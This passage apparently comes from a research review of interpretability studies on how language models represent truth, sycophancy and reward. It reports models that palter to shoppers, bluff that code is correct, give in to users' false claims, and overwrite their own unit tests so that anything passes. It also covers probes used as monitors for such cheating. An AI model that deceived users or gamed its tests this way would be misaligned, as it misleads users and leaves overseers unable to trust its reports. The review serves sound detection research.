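| Llama 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The chat versions lost at least half of the pretrained versions' advantage over guessing. A third, smaller Llama model showed the same pattern. In two Qwen models, the effect appeared only with a much heavier penalty on large probe weights, so it depends partly on how the probe is fitted. Even the pretrained models' score of 0.74 is weak.

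This result and the finding that truth directions survive post-training can both be right, though they seem to conflict. For example, the direction for plain facts could run horizontally in both the pretrained and chat versions of a model. Honest answers might average 0.5 along it and sycophantic ones −0.5 in the pretrained version, but 0.1 and −0.1 in the chat version, where most of the difference between them now runs vertically. A frozen probe tested on cities and chemical symbols would work as well as before, but a probe for plain facts would become much worse at spotting sycophantic lies.

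The drop in AUROC could mean that the sycophantic answers moved or that the plain-fact direction did, because Ying and colleagues fitted a new probe on each version of the model. A change in the direction is less likely given that Du and colleagues found almost no loss on plain facts in Llama 3.1 8B, which both studies used. But Du and colleagues read the activations at the end of a prompt, while Ying and colleagues averaged them over the model's reply. Researchers could settle the question by fitting a probe to plain facts in the pretrained model's replies and applying it, without refitting it, to the chat model's sycophantic replies.

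Ratings may not be the cause either, because comparing only the first and last versions of a model can't separate the effects of feedback training from those of earlier training on example answers. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) includes the versions in between, and tracks a direction for the social status of the person making a claim. In the pretrained model's deep layers, this direction pointed partly away from "false", with a cosine of −0.24. That relationship disappeared after the training on example answers. Later training on preferences strengthened the effect of status inside the model, but didn't start the change. Status is different from sycophancy, but the result is a reason not to attribute every difference between a chat model and a pretrained one to feedback training.

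Ying and colleagues suggest that the new geometry may explain why chat models are more sycophantic. That would require the model to use these directions, which they tested by steering Llama 8B on 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they compared the correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured the change in

log Pr(correct answer) − log Pr(wrong answer).

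Directions specific to one kind of truth raised this by 0.05 on average and the general direction lowered it by 0.07, so the ratio between the two probabilities rose by about 5% and fell by about 7%, respectively. The specific directions worked by making wrong answers less likely rather than correct ones more likely, and they had little effect on questions where the model already preferred the wrong answer.

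The general direction, which was best at detecting lies of every kind, did not help make answers more accurate. The researchers suggest this may be because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, while the test concerned only facts. The sycophancy direction did even more harm. No user stated an opinion in these questions, so the test can't show whether any of the directions controls how readily the model defers to one.

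### Claims that stop following known facts

Du's and Ying's comparisons use finished models from large developers, whose training had many aims. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied models trained with RLHF for immediate user satisfaction. The models acted as shopping assistants for a user who wanted a product with a particular feature. The researchers gave the assistant private information showing that the cheapest product had the feature, showing that it lacked the feature, or leaving the question open. Another language model then judged what the assistant had claimed.

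| What Llama 3 8B knew | Said the product had the feature, before RLHF (%) | After RLHF (%) |
|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| Unknown | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8 | 67.9 |

Liang and colleagues summarised the link between facts and claims with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two sets of categories are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. For a table with three kinds of fact and three kinds of claim (has it, lacks it, uncertain),

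V = √(χ² / 2*N*),

where *N* is the number of cases and χ² measures how far the counts depart from what they would be if claims ignored the facts. V fell from 0.575 to 0.269 after RLHF. The share of responses that received the highest satisfaction rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%.

The researchers also measured the model's beliefs when it made these claims. They asked it about the feature in a multiple-choice question and took the probability of its first answer token as its belief. They then calculated an index of indifference to truth, which is 1 minus the size of the correlation between belief and claim. The index is 0 if claims perfectly follow or reverse beliefs, and 1 if the two are uncorrelated. It rose by 0.285 after RLHF. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth rather than confused about it.

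This comparison is the closest to the problem of pleasing raters, but it gives no direct evidence about activations, because it measures belief through the model's answers to multiple-choice questions, which are also outputs. The model may encode the truth and hide it from customers, or RLHF may have changed how it talks to customers more than how it answers exam-style questions. A probe applied during the sales conversation could help decide between these explanations, but it would have to detect more than a copy of the product information in the prompt.

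Some of the behaviour that satisfied users wouldn't show up as a gap between what is true and what the model says. In the shopping tests, RLHF raised the rate of paltering (misleading someone with true statements) by 57.8%. An assistant that praises an investment fund's past returns and leaves out its risks has said nothing false, so even a perfect truth probe would not flag its sentences. Paltering also became the most damaging of the four habits the researchers measured, judging by the choices people made after talking to the assistant.

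### A frozen probe after honesty collapses

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, read a model's activations after rewards had made it dishonest. The rewards came from a program that checked answers, not from human raters or a model of them.

Suppose a model has to say whether a piece of code is correct. It can answer "buggy" and give an input that makes the code fail, which the checker can confirm. It can also answer "correct", which the checker accepts without proof. Let *r* be the reward for a proved answer, *p* the rate at which the model's attempted proofs succeed, and *b* the reward for the unchecked answer. When the code has a bug, an honest attempt earns *pr* on average and a bluff always earns *b*. In its simplest form, the condition for honesty to survive is therefore

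*pr* / *b* > 1.

GRPO updates the model based on this comparison. If *p* = 0.77, *r* = 1 and *b* = 0.9, then *pr*/*b* is about 0.86. When two of eight sampled answers are bluffs, the group's expected average reward is 0.80. Bluffs score about 0.10 above this and honest attempts score, on average, about 0.03 below it, so training makes bluffing more common.

The condition predicted outcomes well across seven combinations of task and model. Honesty did not collapse in any run that started above 1. Some runs that started slightly below 1 recovered, because practice raised *p* before the honest attempts disappeared. Rewarding proved answers too heavily caused a different problem. At a ratio of 3, two code models came to call about half of the correct programs buggy.

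Bottman and Oblomkov examined a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's activations on a logic task. Each puzzle gave some facts and rules and asked whether a goal followed from them. The unchecked answer was "derivable", and the honest answer to an impossible puzzle was "underivable" with a list of everything that did follow. They made each impossible puzzle by changing one term in a solvable one, so a probe couldn't rely on differences in length or the number of rules.

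They fitted a probe before reinforcement learning at the last token of the prompt, where it was 99% accurate, and then froze it. These are four of the runs:

| Starting *pr*/*b* | Honest answers on impossible puzzles (%) | Refit probe, accuracy (%) | Frozen probe, accuracy at the old cutoff (%) | Frozen probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 97.5 | 50.8 | 0.916 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 97.5 | 54.2 | 0.966 |
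| 0.95 | 85 | 98.3 | 95.0 | 0.999 |
| 3.00 | 100 | 99.6 | 99.2 | 1.000 |

In the ten models whose honesty had collapsed on this task, the frozen probe's AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.99. The probe's scores had shifted as in the earlier toy example. Impossible puzzles now averaged between 2 and 13, above the old cutoff of 0, while solvable ones averaged between 22 and 27. At that cutoff, the probe mostly classified impossible puzzles as solvable, matching the model's false answers, but it still usually scored solvable puzzles higher than impossible ones. Results were similar on harder puzzles, with AUROCs between 0.895 and 0.953 in the collapsed models.

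The frozen probe is better evidence here than the refit one because it wasn't trained on the dishonest models, so it couldn't have found a new direction in them. It also can't have been detecting only the upcoming verdict, since most of the collapsed models answered "derivable" for practically every puzzle. But it might have detected a faint remaining tendency to say "underivable", in which case the hidden knowledge may amount to a badly set answer threshold.

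The reward scheme also gave the model an incentive to track the truth. A valid proof that a goal was derivable earned a reward of 1, more than the unchecked answer earned in runs like these, so the model could still gain reward by recognising solvable puzzles and proving them. Raters who can't tell a sound answer from a plausible one don't provide this extra reward. The rewards also followed a fixed rule, so the model had no rater's opinion to predict. Bottman and Oblomkov's probe shows a representational gap that reward training produced, but it was a probe for derivability, not for what would earn the reward.

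## Directions for agreeing with a user or satisfying a grader

Research on how models represent what earns approval has mostly studied sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, and reward hacking, in which it earns a high score without doing the task.

### Agreeing rightly and agreeing wrongly

When a user suggests an answer, the model can agree or disagree, and its own answer can be true or false:

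| | Model's answer is true | Model's answer is false |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
| Disagrees with the user | Correct disagreement | Incorrect disagreement |

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) looked for separate directions for the two kinds of agreement. A model that repeats a user's claim that 18 − 12 = 5 is showing sycophantic agreement. They also studied praise, such as "You are fantastic", which they added to both right and wrong answers. They used arithmetic and eight sets of simple facts adapted from Marks and Tegmark, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly when no user had given an opinion.

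In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the difference-in-means directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, and directions from the middle layers separated the two behaviours with an AUROC above 0.97. The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both agreement directions at every layer.

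They then steered along each direction. The table gives the average change over all layers, in percentage points.

| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
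| Llama 3.1 8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The evidence that praise is separate from agreement is convincing. It is harder to judge from this table whether the two kinds of agreement are separate from each other, because before steering the model agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. The researchers therefore pushed sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down. A single direction for agreeing with the user could have produced the same numbers, since pushing it up could add only sycophantic agreement when genuine agreement was already at its maximum, and pushing it down would remove mainly genuine agreement when there was almost no sycophantic agreement to remove.

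A harder test avoids most of this problem. On TruthfulQA questions with a user's opinion attached, Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its answers before steering, so steering could either raise or lower that rate. Steering sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as it changed the others, and the ratio for genuine agreement was 2.9. When a user kept pressing a false assumption, steering along the sycophantic direction made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns for the genuine direction.

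### Two directions that could explain three

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the model represents sycophantic and genuine agreement separately. Their results would also follow if it had one direction for agreeing with the user and another, at right angles, for whether the answer is true. Suppose an answer lies at +*a* on the agreement line if it agrees and −*a* if it doesn't, and at +*t* on the truth line if it is true and −*t* if it isn't. With equal numbers of examples in all four cells, the difference-in-means directions are proportional to

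genuine agreement: (*a*, *t*)

sycophantic agreement: (*a*, −*t*)

and the cosine between them is

(*a*² − *t*²) / (*a*² + *t*²).

If the early layers represent agreement but barely represent truth, *t* is close to 0 and the cosine is close to 1. If truth is about as prominent as agreement by layer 25, the cosine is close to 0. A cosine of 0.07 corresponds to *t* being about 0.93 times *a*.

The same account predicts that steering along (*a*, −*t*), which pushes the model towards agreement and away from truth, will mainly affect its answers when the user is wrong. Both pushes then favour the user's answer, but they cancel when the user is right, so genuine agreement barely changes.

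On this reading, the experiment is better evidence than its title suggests that models represent truth separately from approval, because it would show truth and user agreement as two independent properties in the same activations. Researchers could test which reading is right by fitting truth and agreement directions from the four cells, as in Lu's design, and checking whether anything specific to sycophancy remains.

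Two features of the examples limit both interpretations. An answer that agrees with the user also repeats the user's number or word, so an "agreement" direction may just detect that repetition, as the probes for Alice's opinion may have done. Also, the model almost never agreed with false claims unprompted, so the sycophantic examples were presumably texts supplied to it. The direction may therefore reflect how the model processes a sycophantic answer more than how it generates one.

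### Giving in when challenged

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions from TruthfulQA, then responded to the models' own answers with a doubt such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They counted a reversal as sycophantic only if the first answer was right and the second was wrong.

The researchers trained logistic probes to tell reversals from cases where the model stood by a right answer. Probes on Gemma's ordinary layer activations were up to 99.6% accurate. They also trained a separate probe on each attention head, a component that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Only a few heads in the middle layers gave accurate probes.

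Accuracy this high may come partly from detecting apologies. In the published example, the model that gives in begins "You are absolutely correct to question me! My apologies", while the one that holds firm begins "I understand your doubt, but actually". A probe applied after those words could do very well from the apology alone. The most predictive heads attended mainly to the user's doubt and to the model's own apologetic phrases, which is equally consistent with detecting apologies and with representing deference.

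Steering is a better test, and here the heads did better than whole layers.

| Method | Gemma: right answers abandoned (%) | Llama: right answers abandoned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Prompt telling the model to stay truthful | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Random direction in the heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| Sycophancy direction in the heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Sycophancy direction in a layer's activations | 41.2 | 44.2 |

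The effect on Llama is large, although a random direction produced about a third of it. The effect on Gemma is small. The percentages are consistent with a test set of about 164 questions, which would mean Gemma's reversals fell from 35 to 31. Its accuracy after the challenge rose by 11 points, but only about 5 of those points came from keeping right answers it had previously abandoned. The rest came from correcting more of its wrong first answers.

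Genadi and colleagues also compared their sycophancy direction with a truthfulness direction from earlier work by Li and colleagues. The average cosine between the two across heads was −0.22, and they shared about a third of their 32 most predictive heads. The mildly negative cosine makes sense because every sycophantic example ended in a false answer. Steering Gemma towards truthfulness made its first and second answers more accurate but didn't change how often it reversed its answer, while steering against sycophancy reduced reversals with little effect on first answers. So knowing the answer and sticking to it seem to depend on partly different things inside the model.

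### Facts, opinions and two different models

If a direction for giving in to a user is separate from truth, it should also work when there is no true answer to abandon. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tested this with two kinds of conversation. In one, the model corrected a user's false claim, the user pushed back, and the model either held firm or accepted the claim. In the other, the model stayed neutral about a strongly held opinion, the user pushed back in the same way, and the model either remained neutral or adopted the opinion.

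The researchers collected 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic conversations of each kind for each model, balanced for length. They trained probes on one kind and tested them on both.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Gemma-3-12B, AUROC | Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

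The steering directions showed the same pattern. The factual and opinion directions had a cosine similarity of +0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. In Gemma, each direction changed both kinds of sycophancy about equally. In Llama, the opinion direction changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59%, but the factual direction changed it by only 19%.

Gemma therefore seems to have something close to a general direction for giving in, and this can't be a truth direction in reverse, because the opinions were neither true nor false. Llama's two directions have a cosine slightly below zero, which is harder to explain. If giving in about a fact combined giving in about an opinion with a move away from truth, the two directions would share a component and their cosine would be positive. The result suggests that Llama has no such shared component at that layer, or that the two sets of conversations differ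 in some uncontrolled way. Baez and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility and note that factual steering was weaker and less regular on Llama.

Using two separately adjusted directions instead of one combined direction reduced sycophancy modestly. The lowest rates that Llama reached without too many unclear answers fell from 11% to 9% on facts and from 14% to 7% on opinions.

These results suggest that there may not be a single direction for user agreement. Ying and colleagues had already found that probes for ordinary truth hardly transfer to sycophantic lies. Here, in one of the two models, probes fail to transfer even between two kinds of sycophancy.

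### Whether the text gives it away

Few of these studies check whether a probe finds anything that a reader of the transcript could not. Duszenko (2026) made that comparison in *Sycophantic Anchors*, using four models that write out their reasoning. In each conversation, a user described a personal connection to a science topic and then suggested a wrong answer to an exam question. One user said that a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village, then suggested that the movement of tectonic plates causes tidal waves and sedimentation, when the right answer was earthquakes and volcanoes.

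Duszenko looked for where the model committed to an answer by cutting the reasoning off before and after each sentence, letting the model finish it 20 times from each point, and comparing how often it reached the right answer. For example, if the model is right in 16 of 20 completions without a sentence and 4 of 20 with it, the sentence lowers accuracy by 0.6 and counts as a sycophantic anchor at any threshold up to 0.6. Sentences that raise accuracy by at least the threshold count as anchors for correct reasoning.

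Probes on the activations at the end of each sentence then competed with a simple classifier that used only word frequencies. These are the results for anchors that changed accuracy by at least 0.2:

| Model | Probe, balanced accuracy (%) | Words only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 91.9 | 76.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74.0 | 74.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 75.2 | 72.3 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 67.2 | 75.9 |

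The probe was clearly better than word counts on only one model and clearly worse on another. Sycophantic sentences tend to refer to the user and the answer options, while sentences that lead to the right answer tend to use scientific vocabulary, so word counts alone distinguish the two fairly well. With a stricter threshold of 0.5, the probes on the two Qwen models beat word counts by 5.1 and 3.1 points.

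Duszenko suggests that Falcon, which combines two kinds of network, stores the information in the part that the probes didn't read, but no experiment tested this. The layer results offered in support conflict, since one analysis selects layer 34 as Falcon's best and another puts it at chance.

Probes predicted sycophancy with only 55% to 68% accuracy at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, but with 73% to 78% accuracy by the anchor sentence. A fixed policy of siding with the user should be easier to detect from the start. The agreement seems to have come at least partly from the text the models generated.

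### When a preference depends on agreement

All of these directions come from finished models, so they don't show whether training on preferences made the models depend on them. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, worked on the training itself in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They distinguish representing a concept from relying on it. A reward model may well represent that an answer agrees with the user, but it shouldn't prefer the answer for that reason.

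They used preference data that made models sycophantic through its overall pattern, with no single example to blame. The training method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model because it directly widens the margin by which a model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one. The researchers added a penalty,

penalty = average of *ν*²,

where *ν* measures how much that margin changes when the activation moves along the sycophancy direction. The model could go on representing agreement with the user, provided its preferences no longer depended on it.

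Across models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, this reduced sycophancy and preserved general abilities without changing the preference data. Changing only the data or the loss had failed. The original sycophancy direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931 during training, but a refit probe still scored perfectly, so the model still represented sycophancy, though partly along a different direction.

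This is the most direct link in these studies between a sycophancy direction and what preference training rewards. It shows that a learned preference can depend on such a direction, but the researchers chose data that produce sycophancy, so it doesn't show how much an ordinary assistant's behaviour depends on one.

### From the user to the grader

A representation of approval is more useful to a model that games its grader than to one that is polite to a user. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave two small models programming problems and permission to edit the tests that scored them. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing every test. The models could earn full marks either by solving the problem or by replacing its tests with print statements.

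Both models first rewrote the tests, but kept checks that their own programs failed. After about ten training steps, they began attempting the problems honestly, but rarely solved the medium and hard ones. After about 25 steps, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time so that anything would pass. Cheating returned sooner when the researchers limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update. As in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, cheating spread when honest attempts earned too little reward.

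Wu and Tang tracked three directions during training. They fitted each one to 60 pairs of sentences that had nothing to do with programming:

| Direction | One side of a typical pair | The other side |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | The metric counts closed tickets, so close them without fixing anything | The metric counts closed tickets because fixing problems is the goal, so fix them |
| Deception | Create an illusion of correctness so that the evaluator accepts the output | Achieve real correctness so that acceptance reflects quality |
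| Evaluation awareness | This is clearly a test, so perform for the observer | This is an interesting problem |

All three directions classified 20 further pairs perfectly. Refitting them after reinforcement learning gave almost the same directions, with cosine similarities of at least 0.99. The shortcut score rose as cheating spread. It separated cheating answers from the rest with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for control directions for wordiness, formality and code style. The deception score rose only slightly. The evaluation awareness score rose moderately in one model and hardly at all in the other.

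The shortcut direction probably represents the contrast between gaming a measure and doing the work, rather than the grader itself. Both sentences in a shortcut pair mention the metric, so subtracting one from the other removes most of what they have in common, including the grader. The coding results also support this interpretation. A correct program and a successful cheat both earn 3.5, so a direction for expected reward should score them equally, but the shortcut direction separates them almost perfectly. It is closer to a direction that separates true from false among approved answers than to one that tracks endorsement.

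Evaluation awareness is a different property, because a model can represent that it is being graded without representing what the grader would accept. Probes for evaluation awareness are also unreliable. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks for the best of ten probes. Directions fitted to contrasting examples reached medians of only 0.45 to 0.56.

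Wu and Tang used the shortcut score to change the rewards. Their more successful version multiplies the reward *r* of any answer with an above-average score by

1 − 2σ(*z*),

where *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the answer exceeds its group's average. They describe this as a discount, but it is harsher than that. Since σ(*z*) is above 0.5 for any positive *z*, the multiplier is always negative. An answer one standard deviation above average has its reward of 3.5 turned into about −1.6.

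| | Phi-4-mini: cheating (%) | Phi-4-mini: problems solved honestly (%) | Llama-3.2-3B: cheating (%) | Llama-3.2-3B: problems solved honestly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 99.9 | 1.2 | 78.9 | 1.9 |
| Removing the direction while the model writes | 72.3 | 6.1 | 53.4 | 3.0 |
| Penalty from another model acting as judge | 31.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.3 |
| Penalty from the shortcut score | 24.9 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |

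The remedy clearly works in this setting, but the published description of the method can't be right in one detail. Wu and Tang say they read the score at the last token of the prompt. Every answer in a group shares that prompt, so the scores would all be equal and the penalty would never apply. They presumably read it from the answers. An answer that rewrites the tests contains the rewritten tests, and the judge, which was given only text, did nearly as well.

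A forum post, *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, reports a similar result with a half-billion-parameter model and a faulty arithmetic checker. Probes detected the cheating almost perfectly, but so did simple string matching. The model had learned only crude tricks, so the comparison might differ for subtler ones.

Probes may be more useful in larger systems. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and probes that detect it in real time. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Qu (2026) prepared a monitor on an early version of a coding model, without examples of the model cheating. The same monitor, unchanged, still caught cheating that later training had amplified. A signal that accompanies cheating shows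 that a model's activations differ when it cheats, but the signal may not contain a prediction of what the grader will say.

### Why a user's opinion can't stand in for a rater's verdict

Suppose users state an opinion on 1,000 questions and are right on 800. Raters who check the facts will endorse the users' answers 800 times, while raters who share the users' misconceptions will endorse all 1,000. A direction that tracks agreement with the user would predict the first group's verdicts with 80% accuracy and the second group's with 100%, so finding one in a model reveals little about what its raters rewarded.

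Reward models differ in how closely agreement aligns with reward. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying these models, compares directions for six qualities with the direction used to compute each model's score. The cosine for agreement was 0.34 in the Skywork model and 0.07 in ArmoRM. Agreement was the quality most closely aligned with reward in Skywork, but the two directions were still far from identical.

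Even the figure for Skywork should be interpreted cautiously, because confidence and hedging are near opposites, but both had positive cosines with reward (0.26 and 0.25). The six directions may therefore share a component that has little to do with the qualities they are named after. The library's steering test adds less evidence than it seems to, because the change in reward for each quality was about 2.9 times its cosine. If the researchers added each direction at the point from which the model computes its score, this constant ratio would follow from arithmetic alone.

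Unlike a rater's opinion, a user's opinion is in the prompt, where the model can copy it. Much of what raters wrongly approve also involves no user opinion. For example, someone who asks for a program hasn't said whether it works, so when a rater misses a bug, a probe for agreement with the user has no agreement to detect.

Praise and agreement are independent, which is consistent with the idea that feedback training teaches a model separate habits that please raters, without a general estimate of how a rater will judge a response. But the model could also form such an estimate in earlier layers and use it for both habits. Steering one habit at a time can't distinguish these cases.

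### The missing measurement

The obvious experiment would fit a direction in a feedback-trained model to the scores that its raters or reward model would give each answer, then compare that direction with a truth direction on the same answers. A limited search found no study that does this. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) address a closely related subject in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, where they look for a learned precursor to reward hacking before the hacking becomes visible. *reward-lens* has the reward direction, but in the reward model rather than the model it trains, and truth isn't one of its six qualities.

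Researchers could test for separate directions with standard data and methods. They would need reward scores for answers known to be true or false, on questions the model can answer. They would fit one linear probe to the rewards, with weights *u*, and another to truth, then check whether each probe still predicted its own property when the other was held constant.

Passing both tests wouldn't show that *u* reflects something the model learned about its raters, because rewards also vary with length, tone and layout, which any language model represents. One check is to predict the rewards from the text alone. Another is to repeat the fit on the model from before feedback training. If that earlier version predicts the rewards just as well, *u* reflects general features of good writing instead.

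A stronger check would use two sets of raters with different blind spots. One set might overlook programs that fail on empty input, and the other might overlook programs that fail on very large numbers. Researchers would train one copy of a model on each set's ratings, then test both copies on programs whose faults either copy can identify when asked. If each copy has learned to represent its own raters' approval, its activations should predict those raters' mistakes better than the other set's.

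## Whether hidden knowledge is only a badly set answer threshold

A probe can be more accurate than a model's own answers because the model's threshold for answering "yes" is badly set, not because the model says what raters would endorse. When a model answers a yes-no question, it assigns a probability to each answer and usually outputs the more probable one. If it is strongly biased towards "yes", it may call every statement true even though it assigns "yes" a higher probability for true statements than for false ones. A probe would then seem to have uncovered hidden knowledge, although the model's output probabilities already contained it. This may also explain why the frozen probe still ranked puzzles correctly after reinforcement learning had made a model dishonest.

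### A model that always answers yes

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), Villuri, Shaik and Doboli found a clear case of this in the small model Qwen3-0.6B. They gave it the premises of an argument and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. They made the invalid half by changing one element of a valid conclusion, usually by negating it. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

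A linear probe on the same model's activations had an AUROC of 0.964. The arguments came in 30 logical structures, each written for 20 subject areas, and the researchers always tested the probe on a structure not in its training data.

They then looked at the model's own preference for YES over NO, called the margin:

*m* = log Pr(YES) − log Pr(NO).

The model answers YES whenever the margin *m* is above 0, which it was on all 1,200 items. But valid conclusions tended to have larger margins than invalid ones, with an AUROC of 0.887. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above 0, so these differences never changed the answer.

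To fix this, the researchers replaced the cutoff of 0 with a single number fitted on 29 structures, then tested it on the thirtieth. The best cutoff was about 2.93, where YES is about 19 times as probable as NO, and it raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The median margin worked equally well as a cutoff and required no labels, only the knowledge that half the conclusions were valid.

Putting four worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect. Accuracy rose to about 82%, and the average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above 0 to almost exactly 0. The margin's AUROC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893, so the examples mostly shifted the margins relative to the cutoff. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90.2%, which suggests that reasoning added information as well.

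The larger Qwen3 models did not have this bias:

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free to write anything (%) | 50.0 | 93.2 | 84.8 |
| Accuracy, forced to choose YES or NO (%) | 50.0 | 92.3 | 94.3 |
| Margin, AUROC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe, AUROC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage, before rounding | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 8B model did worse than the 4B model in free writing because 113 of its responses contained neither YES nor NO. Someone who compared a probe only with the model's written answers might have mistaken this formatting problem for hidden knowledge.

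At 8B, the probe's advantage was so small that its 95% confidence interval began almost exactly at 0. The 4B results also show why testing a probe only on a model's mistakes is misleading. The 4B model made 82 errors, and the probe gave the right verdict on 52 of them (63.4%). But the probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, so it made about 60 errors, roughly 30 of them on items the model had answered correctly. Its net gain over the model was about 22 items in 1,200.

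### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model's answers might carry no information about the truth. Each row below shows hypothetical margins for two true and two false statements. All four margins in each row are above 0, so the model answers YES to every statement.

| Case | Margins, true statements | Margins, false statements | Probe scores, true statements | Probe scores, false statements | Best accuracy after moving the margin's cutoff |
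|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | 5, 4 | 2, 1 | 3, 2 | −2, −3 | 100% |
| Concealed | 5, 1 | 5, 1 | 3, 2 | −2, −3 | 50% |
| Absent | 5, 1 | 5, 1 | 2, −2 | 2, −2 | 50% |

If the model is only miscalibrated, a new cutoff is enough, such as 3 in this example. If its knowledge is concealed, no cutoff helps, but a probe can still separate true from false. If the knowledge is absent, the probe fails too, at least if the probe is linear. Only the concealed case requires access to the activations, and it is also the one to expect if a model represented the truth but answered according to something else.

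On the logic task, Qwen3-0.6B was mostly miscalibrated, with a little concealment. The result was different on a second task, which described an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether the ant ended at a stated position. Each wrong position was the correct endpoint of another path, so the position alone gave no clue. With four to six moves, the margin's AUROC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, so there was little knowledge to find. With two or three moves, the gap was wider, at 0.587 for the margin and 0.704 for the probe.

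That difference of about 0.12 is larger than the one on the logic task, and it comes from the better-controlled test. A badly set threshold can't explain a difference in AUROC, so the threshold explanation is incomplete even for the model that fits it best.

The threshold explanation also fails when a model confuses its answer labels. When the 4B model had to answer "B" for valid conclusions and "A" for invalid ones, its margin had an AUROC of 0.03 with one ordering of the options. It was separating valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but attaching the wrong letter to each. Moving the cutoff can't correct a reversed ranking, and nothing about the reversal suggests sycophancy.

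### An offset that came before post-training

A bias towards YES can exist before feedback training, although that training is a plausible source because raters often like agreement. Villuri and colleagues tested versions of the models from before post-training, and the 0.6B version already answered YES to nearly everything. Its average margin was 2.6 standard deviations above 0, and the margin's AUROC was 0.91. The 4B version had almost no offset and was 91.4% accurate.

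Preference training therefore didn't create the offset, though it may have enlarged it. The post-trained 0.6B model's average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above 0. The comparison with the earlier version is hard to interpret, however, because the two versions saw different prompt formats, and the AUROC of the post-trained model's margin fell to 0.60 when it was given the earlier version's format.

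### Why other studies found larger gaps

Researchers had raised a similar doubt in 2023. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared probes with output probabilities in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, neither of which had feedback training. They sorted the disagreements into three kinds:

- In confabulation, the output is confident and wrong while the probe is unsure.
- In heterogeneity, the probe and the output are each better on different questions.
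- In "deception", the output is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. They kept this word from earlier work, without implying that the model intended anything.

Confident contradictions were common only on CREAK, a set of factual claims, where the probes also made many errors. Elsewhere, the probes did better than the outputs mainly because they were better calibrated: their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. On science questions, GPT-J's outputs were 84.1% accurate and the probe was 88.6% accurate. A suitably weighted average of the two reached 90.5%, so each had information the other lacked.

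GPT-J's largest gap was also on CREAK, where its outputs were 50.4% accurate and the probe was 71.0% accurate. A model that always gave the same answer would score about 50%, so a badly set threshold could have produced much of this gap. The probe also had the advantage of learning from many labelled examples, while the model answered without any. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL itself on labelled answers, its outputs beat the probe by 6.9 points on science questions and 4.0 on CREAK, but lost by 1.7 on a third dataset.

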